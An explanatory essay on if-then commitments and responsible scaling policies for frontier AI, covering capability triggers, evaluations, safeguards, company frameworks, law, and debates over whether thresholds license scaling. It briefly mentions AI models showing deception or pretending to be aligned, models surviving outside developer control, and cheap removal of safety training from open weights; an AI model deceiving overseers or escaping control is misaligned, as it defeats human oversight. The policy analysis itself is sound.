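# If-then commitments as a governance mechanism for AI risk

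## What an if-then commitment is and how one works

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays building or releasing the model until they are. The capability is the trigger, which many documents also call a threshold or a tripwire. It is usually one that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a weapon. The safeguards might be filters that stop users from reaching that capability, or protection against theft of the model.

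If-then commitments address uncertainty about when AI models will need strong safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Strong safeguards are costly, and some take a long time to develop. Requiring them for every model would burden the developers of many harmless models, but waiting until the first disaster to require them could allow a pandemic. An if-then commitment postpones the cost until tests indicate a need and specifies in advance what the developer will do then.

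METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and Holden Karnofsky with help on the framing. The AI company Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In September 2024, Karnofsky set out the general form in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He used the term "if-then commitments", which he credits to an earlier paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

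Most if-then commitments now appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve published or updated theirs in 2025. The report describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks, but not every framework contains one in full. In the tally in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of twelve frameworks define capability thresholds, and all nine also contain safeguards and some condition for halting deployment or development. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have safeguards but no such thresholds. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no published framework for six organisations that agreed to the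 Seoul commitments at the summit or later, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### Weights, evaluations and elicitation

A trained model's weights are the very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. A company that offers a model through a website can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but these protections don't apply to a copy of the weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Karnofsky cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from openly released models. This is why commitments about misuse nearly always come with commitments about security.

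Developers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it is near a trigger. The results depend partly on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by writing better prompts, training it further on the task, giving it tools such as a web browser, or letting it make several attempts. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so elicitation also includes testing a version that does not refuse. A tester who mistook refusal for inability would miss dangerous capabilities that a thief or a clever user could unlock. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's tally include a commitment to full elicitation. OpenAI concedes in its framework that any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what the model may later prove able to do.

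Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have memorised similar problems from its training data. Test designers therefore try to keep their questions and answers off the public web.

### A worked example: advice on weapons

Karnofsky's example addresses the worry that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to produce such weapons, and very few of those would want to. A model that coached a novice through the work, answering questions and diagnosing mistakes, would remove the shortage of expertise and leave only the shortage of people with the intent. The danger would also depend on factors outside AI, and Karnofsky grants that tight enough controls on materials might stop even a well-advised attacker.

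The trigger in the example is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Footnotes in the Carnegie Endowment paper describe this person as having a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A substantial chance is, for instance, one greater than 10 percent. The footnotes set no threshold for catastrophic damage but offer the losses from Covid-19 as a point of reference. Which models meet the trigger depends on each of these figures. An attacker with a doctorate and a few million dollars would need much less help, so a far weaker model would meet it.

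No one can test for this ability directly, because a success would be a disaster. The ideal experiment would recruit people who fit the description, give them equipment, the internet, textbooks and the model, and instruct them to make and release the weapon. A control group would try the same without the model, since a 10 percent success rate wouldn't show that the model had helped if the control group did just as well.

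Karnofsky therefore describes a range of substitutes. Researchers can have participants attempt the hardest parts of the process with a harmless stand-in, which is safe but still slow and expensive. They can also run the study with human experts playing the part of a future model. Only some participants can message an expert, so the researchers learn at which steps advice helps most. Researchers can then use the transcripts for automated tests, in which a model answers a question that a participant asked and graders compare its reply with the expert's. The simplest substitutes are question sets on chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote.

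A model that fails an easy test, such as answering questions about biology, is unlikely to manage the harder task of guiding a novice through months of practical work, but a model that passes may not manage it either. As models improve and pass more of these tests, the developer can no longer show that the risk is low and cannot yet show that it is high. Karnofsky judged in 2024 that even the best models were not close to the trigger. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers announced early warnings from their tests or said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they strengthened the model's safeguards as a precaution.

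The usual way to allow for such uncertainty is a buffer, a margin between the test result that prompts action and the capability that people fear, so that the "then" part takes effect early. Anthropic's first policy measured this margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the feared capability would appear, and it promised to test at every fourfold increase. If the tests trigger at an effective compute of C, the danger begins at 6C. A model just below C passes, and by the next test it can have grown to at most 4C. That leaves room for growth by a further factor of 1.5 while the evaluators finish their work.

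The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that capability rises smoothly with compute and that someone knows the capability level at which danger begins. Anthropic (2026) admits to trouble with the second assumption in its public log of policy changes. In an October 2024 entry, the company wrote that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

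When a model reaches the trigger, Karnofsky's rule requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. To check the protection against misuse, a developer can employ a red team, which attacks the safeguards and certifies them only if its attacks fail. The security of the weights is harder to certify because one weakness can defeat the other protections. Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew on guidelines from RAND, a research institute, about what it takes to keep out attackers of different strengths.

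A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not deploy the model, or even store it. The ban on storage leads to a pause in development, because a company that may not keep such a model has to stop training before it makes one. METR's 2023 proposal set out a different response for each missing safeguard. A developer without protection against misuse would withhold the model from its own staff as well as customers. If its security was inadequate, it would guard the existing weights as well as it could and build no more models with that capability until its security was adequate.

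Read strictly, the same rule would forbid the open release of any model that meets the trigger. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download them without having to steal them and can remove the restrictions on use. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding such releases but leaves the question unsettled, because open models bring large benefits, and some risks may justify better security at a company without justifying the loss of those benefits.

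### What a commitment has to settle

The example describes the trigger and the safeguards in some detail but includes little about who does what. A commitment meant to govern a real company must specify what to test, when to test it, who runs the tests, who decides that a model has met the trigger, what must follow, who may change the rule, and what happens on breach. Many published frameworks leave several of these open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice.

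The most basic failure is vagueness about what to test. Frameworks tend to define the risk a company will accept with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of a measurable condition, and no company in the study scored above 25 percent on this. Two people can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed the line. Even a precise criterion can be inadequate if it doesn't measure the model's capabilities. The developer xAI, for example, requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment. This tests the safeguard by measuring how often the model refuses, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals.

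If a commitment doesn't specify when to test, a model can cross the threshold between tests. A developer that tests only before public release may also hold a dangerous model for months before testing it, while staff use it and thieves have reason to steal it. Microsoft's framework therefore provides for initial tests during training and at least every six months. Naver's aims for tests every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

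Who runs the tests matters because elicitation takes skill and effort. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have known whether a low score came from the model's limits or from a poor test. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testers when they are "available and feasible" and the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing, which leaves the choice with the company.

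Someone then has to declare that the model has met the trigger. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and may accept any remaining risk. At Naver, the board decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't clearly specify who has the final say or a veto. This is most damaging when an evaluation result is unclear, because if no one has to rule on it, the easiest course is to carry on as before. A commitment can prevent that by setting the burden of proof, for instance by requiring the safeguards unless the evaluators can show that the model falls short of the trigger.

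An if-then commitment must fix the response as well as the trigger, or the trigger only serves as a warning. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but did not say which safeguards went with which level. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies still use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and tend to promise to develop safeguards when they could name specific ones. Some also measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lapse lowers the standard for others. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was unusually definite. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing, and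 it would pause the training of any comparable model until its security was sufficient.

That passage also shows why the power to amend matters, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some small edits had larger effects. In May 2025, for example, the company amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. A rule that nobody could change would be worse in some ways, because it would lock in an ill-informed first guess about what to test. But a company that can rewrite a rule at will just before it would apply has promised very little. Anthropic's procedure requires board approval and a public record of every change. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such records, outsiders cannot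 easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

If-then commitments often carry no penalty for breach. In the same October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, which seems right, and it deserves some credit for disclosing the lapse. But it responded by lengthening the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. Nothing in a purely voluntary policy prevents a company from judging its own breach and then rewriting the rule, as Anthropic did here.

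### Company policy, law and treaty

An if-then commitment can be a company's voluntary policy, a legal duty or an agreement between states, and the answers to the questions above depend on which it is. Under a voluntary policy, the company writes the trigger, runs the tests and can withdraw the commitment. METR and Karnofsky both saw such policies as a way to try out tests and safeguards quickly, but expected them to be insufficient without regulation. A company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful one, so both allowed for an escape clause that lets a developer loosen its commitment if competitors go ahead without equivalent safeguards.

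A company under a legal duty is no longer free to abandon its rule, but it may still be free to write it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds and safeguards, and to comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds. Fines run up to $1 million per violation of the framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A likely and perverse effect is that vaguer frameworks are harder to violate.

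The European Union asks for more. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act, companies must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and proceed with development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with mandatory obligations, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Here too the developer sets the thresholds, though under more detailed instructions. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both of these laws and for New York's RAISE Act. A stricter law would itself specify the trigger and the safeguards. In 2024, Karnofsky thought this was premature and that the practices might be mature enough in about two years.

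If-then commitments between states are still only a proposal. METR mentioned treaties and conditional sanctions as possible later versions, and Karnofsky thought some international coordination would probably be necessary, because capabilities become cheaper over time and more actors can then build them. The closest thing so far is the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to set thresholds with input from their home governments and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the signatories were companies, so a breach would not mean that a state had broken an agreement.

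## The case for conditional commitments as common ground

A law or treaty on dangerous AI would need support from people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive, or whether it ever will. The main political argument for if-then commitments is that these people can accept the same rule without settling that disagreement. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky called such a commitment "an appealing compromise". People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would expect the rule to require strong safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never would expect it to require little beyond testing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about very rapid AI progress, similarly argues that, apart from the cost of the tests, if-then commitments need not slow development until their conditions are met.

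Karnofsky had already made the argument in 2023. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, at between 10 and 90 percent if such AI arrived fairly soon. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused. But some people thought the risks were far-fetched. Others thought researchers would solve the problems in time but needed more capable models to do so, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Karnofsky thought they could all support a pause under certain conditions. He thought it mattered more to agree that a pause might be necessary than to get the exact conditions right, since people could revise those later. Karnofsky isn't a neutral party, since he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025.

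### An example with numbers

Suppose a government is considering an if-then rule for the next three years. The figures here are invented. Testing costs $30 million over the period. If a model meets the trigger, the safeguards and the delay cost another $1 billion. Without safeguards, that model would have a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, so the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. For now, assume the tests make no mistakes and the safeguards always work.

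An optimist puts the chance that a model will meet the trigger within three years at 2 percent, and a pessimist puts it at 80 percent. The optimist's expected cost is $30 million plus 2 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million, and the expected benefit is 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million. The table compares the if-then rule with a rule that requires the same safeguards immediately, whatever the models can do.

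| | Optimist (2%) | Pessimist (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Expected cost of the if-then rule | $50 million | $830 million |
| Net benefit of the if-then rule | $50 million | $3,170 million |
| Cost of immediate safeguards | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Net benefit of immediate safeguards | −$900 million | $3,000 million |

Both accept the if-then rule, but only the pessimist would accept immediate safeguards. Let p be the chance that a model meets the trigger, T the cost of testing, S the cost of the safeguards and B the harm they prevent. The rule is worth having if pB > T + pS. When B > S, this requires p > T/(B − S), which is 0.75 percent in this example. Two people who disagree widely about timing can therefore both gain from the rule.

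The result depends on them agreeing about everything else. Suppose the optimist thinks that a model past the trigger would have only a 0.5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The safeguards would then cost $1 billion to prevent an expected loss of $500 million, so the rule would not be worth adopting even if the trigger were certain to be met tomorrow. An if-then commitment can bridge a disagreement about when a capability will arrive, but it helps much less when people disagree about how dangerous the capability is.

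### What the two sides still have to agree on

Even people who agree on the danger have to decide where to set the trigger, what counts as meeting it, how many false alarms to tolerate and which safeguards are enough. For biological weapons, for example, one person may want the trigger to be a model's ability to help a novice, and another its ability to help a trained biologist.

People who compromise on a commitment's wording may still read the same evidence differently. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, reported in August 2026 that current models significantly outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. A pessimist could take that as a sign that the trigger is close. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary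 government intervention* (2026), stress that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how.

Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years. All of them thought that AI could soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. But Kapoor and Narayanan think such scores are weak evidence that a model can do the corresponding job, while the *AI 2027* team treats some of them as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. A trigger defined by a benchmark would therefore satisfy the *AI 2027* team but seem arbitrary to Kapoor and Narayanan.

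False alarms matter much more to the optimist. If the tests wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless models, the optimist's expected cost rises by about $98 million, to $148 million, and the rule is no longer worth it for the optimist. The pessimist's cost rises by only $20 million. Missed detections matter more to the pessimist. If the tests miss half of the dangerous models, the pessimist is left with $2 billion of expected harm and the optimist with $50 million. A wider buffer reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the two will want different buffers even if they agree on every fact about the tests.

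The two sides may also disagree about the safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan think that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting a leading model gains little time. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. It is hard to see which safeguards both sides would certify as sufficient.

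### Why agreement may dissolve near the trigger

Signing costs little in expectation for anyone who thinks the trigger is unlikely to be met. If the chance of meeting it is 2 percent, the optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent expects to lose $40 million on the rule, which may be a small price for goodwill or for avoiding a stricter law. Once a model meets the trigger, the same person expects a net loss of $500 million from honouring the rule. The disagreement about severity existed from the start, but too little money was at stake to make it worth arguing about.

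While nobody knows which company will reach the trigger first, each may want a rule that binds whoever does. Near the trigger, the leading company knows that it will bear most of the burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to the public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a related argument, that some solutions are available only behind a "veil of ignorance" about who will gain power from advanced AI. The change in companies' incentives is a good reason to make commitments early, and a reason to expect support to weaken later unless something other than goodwill binds the signatories.

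A short forum post, *Retroactive if-then commitments*, suggests that this has already happened in a way. Its author imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed certain behaviours, such as deception or pretending to be aligned. AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and development has continued. This is weak evidence, because nobody signed that commitment and the author chose the conditions in hindsight. But the post illustrates how the dispute would go. The author grants that people could argue about whether models reached the milestones, and replies that a system which looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause. Someone who signed believing that a pause required proof of danger would not accept that.

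### The optimists' objections

Some people who doubt the danger don't accept that they would lose little under the rule, partly because the benefits forgone could be large and hard to foresee. IFP, which supports some preparation, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. Kapoor and Narayanan add that limits on what companies may release restrict the many people who would use a model well in order to stop a few who would not. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and commerce. The example includes all such losses in its $1 billion figure for safeguards and delay. If the true figure were above $5 billion, the rule would not be worthwhile at any probability. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people think nobody can usefully weigh such losses and benefits in advance.

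Another objection is that the harms are speculative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", in a remark Time quoted in 2024. More recently, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the claim that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI poses misuse risks, but want stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm, especially where resilience could address the same risk. An if-then commitment partly meets this objection because it triggers restrictions only after a test result. But the test measures what a model can do, and people can still disagree about whether anyone would use it to cause a disaster.

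The investor David Sacks has raised a third objection, that such rules protect the leading companies. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for state regulation that he said was damaging startups. In July 2026, he cited a Chinese model's strength to argue for "permissionless innovation" with targeted measures against risks (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). Anthropic had recently proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. By September, Sacks wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar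 tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The worry about startups is partly justified. Companies whose models are far below a capability trigger don't have to meet the requirements attached to it, but they may still have to pay for tests, and $30 million is a much heavier burden for a startup than for a market leader. A cheap screening test for weaker models would help. The argument for relying on liability instead is less convincing, because courts award damages after the harm and no company could pay for a pandemic. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the disasters that if-then commitments are meant to prevent.

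### The pessimists' objection

Many pessimists think that no practical test is conservative enough. Karnofsky largely concedes this, since no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability. He writes that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. A test that almost never missed a dangerous model would have to flag nearly every capable one. The rule would then burden developers about as much as requiring safeguards immediately, which optimists reject. Some pessimists also object that setting a threshold gives developers permission to scale up to it.

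In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' judgement. So he prefers a conditional rule to no rule, but he doesn't consider it an adequate compromise.

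An immediate pause also has trouble finding support. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for one on a panel in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". A conditional pause would raise some of the same problems once a model met the trigger, since someone would have to check that other developers had stopped too.

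### The coalition so far

The idea attracted support beyond the companies that wrote safety frameworks. In 2024, AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with others, recommended if-then commitments in *Science*. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, then built on their work by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time*.

The camps have agreed more easily on the "if" than on the "then". The joint essay in Asterisk by Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team supports independent audits, more transparency and greater government expertise, but does not propose that any finding should halt development. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes Narayanan and Kapoor's plans for an early warning system that would identify when AI agents cross capability thresholds. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient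 for large effects in the world, so they would use the thresholds for information and not as automatic triggers.

In February 2026, Karnofsky judged that there was far less political will to slow AI down as needed for safety than he and many others had hoped. Some of the original hopes for these policies now looked untenable to him, though he did not consider the matter settled. He thought the lack of support was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He also thought no regulation had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set circumstances. That slightly understates what the EU's code requires, though the code lets developers judge what risk is acceptable.

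Interest revived within months, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP responded with an if-then version of the request, in which policymakers would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company exceeded one, incentives would push it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI. IFP suggests, as Karnofsky did, that concrete thresholds might let people with different predictions compromise. Its version also makes the "then" part cheaper. If the safeguards in the example cost $400 million and worked equally well, the optimist could accept the rule even with a 10 percent rate of false alarms, since the expected cost would be about $77 million against a benefit of $100 million.

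By September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported a coordinated slowdown. But Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders took offense at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

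## The objection that thresholds permit everything below them

A rule that requires developers to stop when a model has a certain capability can sound like permission to continue until then. Many people who want an immediate slowdown in AI development oppose if-then commitments for this reason. They think companies are already taking unacceptable risks, and that setting a threshold above current capabilities makes those risks look approved.

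Simeon Campos (2023), writing as simeon_c in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared Anthropic's first policy and METR's proposal with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. Under that standard, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, stating how bad an outcome would be and how likely. It then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates the risks and reduces them until they fall within the limit. Campos objected that if-then commitments skip the first step, because they name a capability and a test for it but don't state what chance of catastrophe remains when a model passes.

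### Risks below the line

Thresholds also affect who has the burden of proof. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a company that wants to build a reactor to show that the design's calculated risk of core damage is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Under a capability threshold, a developer may continue as long as its tests don't reveal the dangerous capability. So if no one knows enough to judge the risk, the reactor company has to wait but the AI developer can proceed. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, takes a similar position for the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

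An if-then commitment can put the burden of proof on the developer instead, and Anthropic's did so at least once. In May 2025, the company strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its new model helping someone build a weapon was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic itself decided when its case was no longer good enough, and it responded by improving its safeguards rather than halting.

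Developers may also treat a risk below the threshold as if it were zero. Anthropic's first policy described models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of its tiers of required safeguards, as "unlikely" to be able to survive on their own outside the company's control. Campos asked whether this meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate the lower figure. He also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Several answered above 1 percent, and the highest estimate was 5 percent. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence, and the estimates look high. But the absence of a disaster since May 2025 hardly refutes them, because even with a 5 percent annual risk, the chance of getting through a year and a half safely is about 92 percent.

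Less extreme harms also fall below the threshold. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current models. People have used its chatbot in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. A threshold for catastrophes doesn't permit such uses, since Anthropic can forbid them in its terms of service, but the threshold may draw attention away from them.

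Small risks can also add up unnoticed when each developer assesses only its own models. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release twenty models in a year, each just short of its trigger and each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 3.9 percent. ISO 31000 asks organisations to consider how their risks combine, but a safety framework usually covers one company's models and assigns no one to calculate the total risk across companies.

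Thresholds also need tests, and the people who build them could be doing other work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the AI safety community's focus on tests and company policies was a very damaging mistake. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, he argued that the community had spent years building evaluations and negotiating those policies when it should have pressed governments to slow AI down directly.

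### The defence: a pause with conditions

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, argued in October 2023 that such policies were "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it and can write that condition into an if-then commitment. Someone who wants a full stop can set a condition practically impossible to meet. Hubinger also thought that companies and governments would give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they might accept strict conditions on later models.

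His version left a deliberate gap for models that might be capable of taking over. He wanted the policies to state openly that no one yet knew what evidence would show such models to be safe. Developers would have to stop at that point until researchers understood the models well enough to rule out hidden dangerous aims. Developers may scale until they reach such a threshold, but must then prove that going further is safe.

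Hubinger also replied to Campos, agreeing that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought their real disagreement was whether putting such policies into law would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass. Hubinger thought it would make them easier to pass, and he expected AI's growing economic impact to create many opportunities to revise the rules. Campos thought there would be too little time for such revisions.

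Karnofsky favoured a conditional pause because it could win broader support, and he did not argue that everything below the thresholds was safe. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that transformative AI could arrive soon and that the world was unprepared. He was uncomfortable with opposing an improvement on the grounds that other people might mistake it for a solution, and preferred to accept it while continuing to argue that it was not enough.

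Paul Christiano similarly argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a pause would be much more feasible once there were good safety standards and significant evidence of hazardous capabilities. Like Karnofsky, he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

These replies work well if the alternative was no rule at all, but less well if a stronger rule was achievable. Critics of thresholds often conflate three claims that rest on quite different evidence: that thresholds logically permit scaling, that they make scaling look legitimate, and that they displaced stronger rules.

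### Whether a threshold is a licence

"Stop if the model can do X" does not imply "continue if it can't". Similarly, a driver who stays below the speed limit can still be guilty of careless driving. Lawyers use "safe harbour" for a rule that does protect anyone who meets its conditions. US copyright law, for example, shields websites from damages for what their users upload if they remove infringing material when notified and meet certain other conditions.

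Like speed limits, most if-then commitments forbid some conduct without approving everything else. A company's own policy can't give it immunity from lawsuits, and the company can still hold back a model for other reasons. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had already dropped its pledge to pause, so the pledge can't have forced the delay.

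The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a safe harbour, because developers can show compliance with the law by signing it. A developer that sets itself generous risk tiers and stays within them can therefore readily argue that it has complied.

Some advocates also claimed more than a threshold can establish. Falling short of a trigger shows only that a model has not demonstrated one particular capability. Yet in 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published a graph that included a "safe region". Campos objected that METR had given no argument for this picture, and that he and others expected the risk to become unmanageable.

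### Whether thresholds make scaling look responsible

There is better evidence that thresholds lend legitimacy to scaling. Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" implied that scaling would continue regardless of the test results. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, and Karnofsky later leaned towards agreeing that another name would be better.

Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company. He had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push forward AI capabilities. Many of the employees said it had not, and that the policy, unlike any vague earlier promise, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. If his account is accurate, employees were using a commitment about future models to answer a complaint about present ones.

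Anthropic has used its policy in a similar way in public. In September 2026, a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests and its responsible scaling policy, among other things. Seven months earlier, it had removed the policy's pledge to pause. The response shows that the company relies on the policy to reassure people, but it doesn't show that many people are reassured.

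On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

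The statement doesn't mention the pause, but the Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), does. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that one of the Center's three charges was that Anthropic had weakened its policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The others were that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about its dangers, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

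*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include both the founder of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so the signatures reveal little about what people think of thresholds. The word "quietly" also seems unfair, since Anthropic announced that it was dropping the pause and Karnofsky published a long defence of the change the same day.

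The complaint about the pause also fits poorly with the idea that thresholds merely permit scaling. If the pledge had only permitted scaling, removing it would have made no difference, but the Center evidently thought the pledge had some restraining effect. In March, its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. The charge about branding fits the objection better, because a company can drop a pledge and keep the reputation it gained from making it.

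### Whether thresholds displaced stronger rules

Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into plans built around conditional commitments. Karnofsky disputes this because interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and had other purposes, and he doubts that most people in AI safety worked on either. Habryka first wrote that most of Anthropic's safety efforts in 2024 and 2025 were oriented around its scaling policy, but later put the policy's share of the company's work at 15 to 20 percent. These are all impressions from people with a stake in the argument, and nobody seems to have done a proper count.

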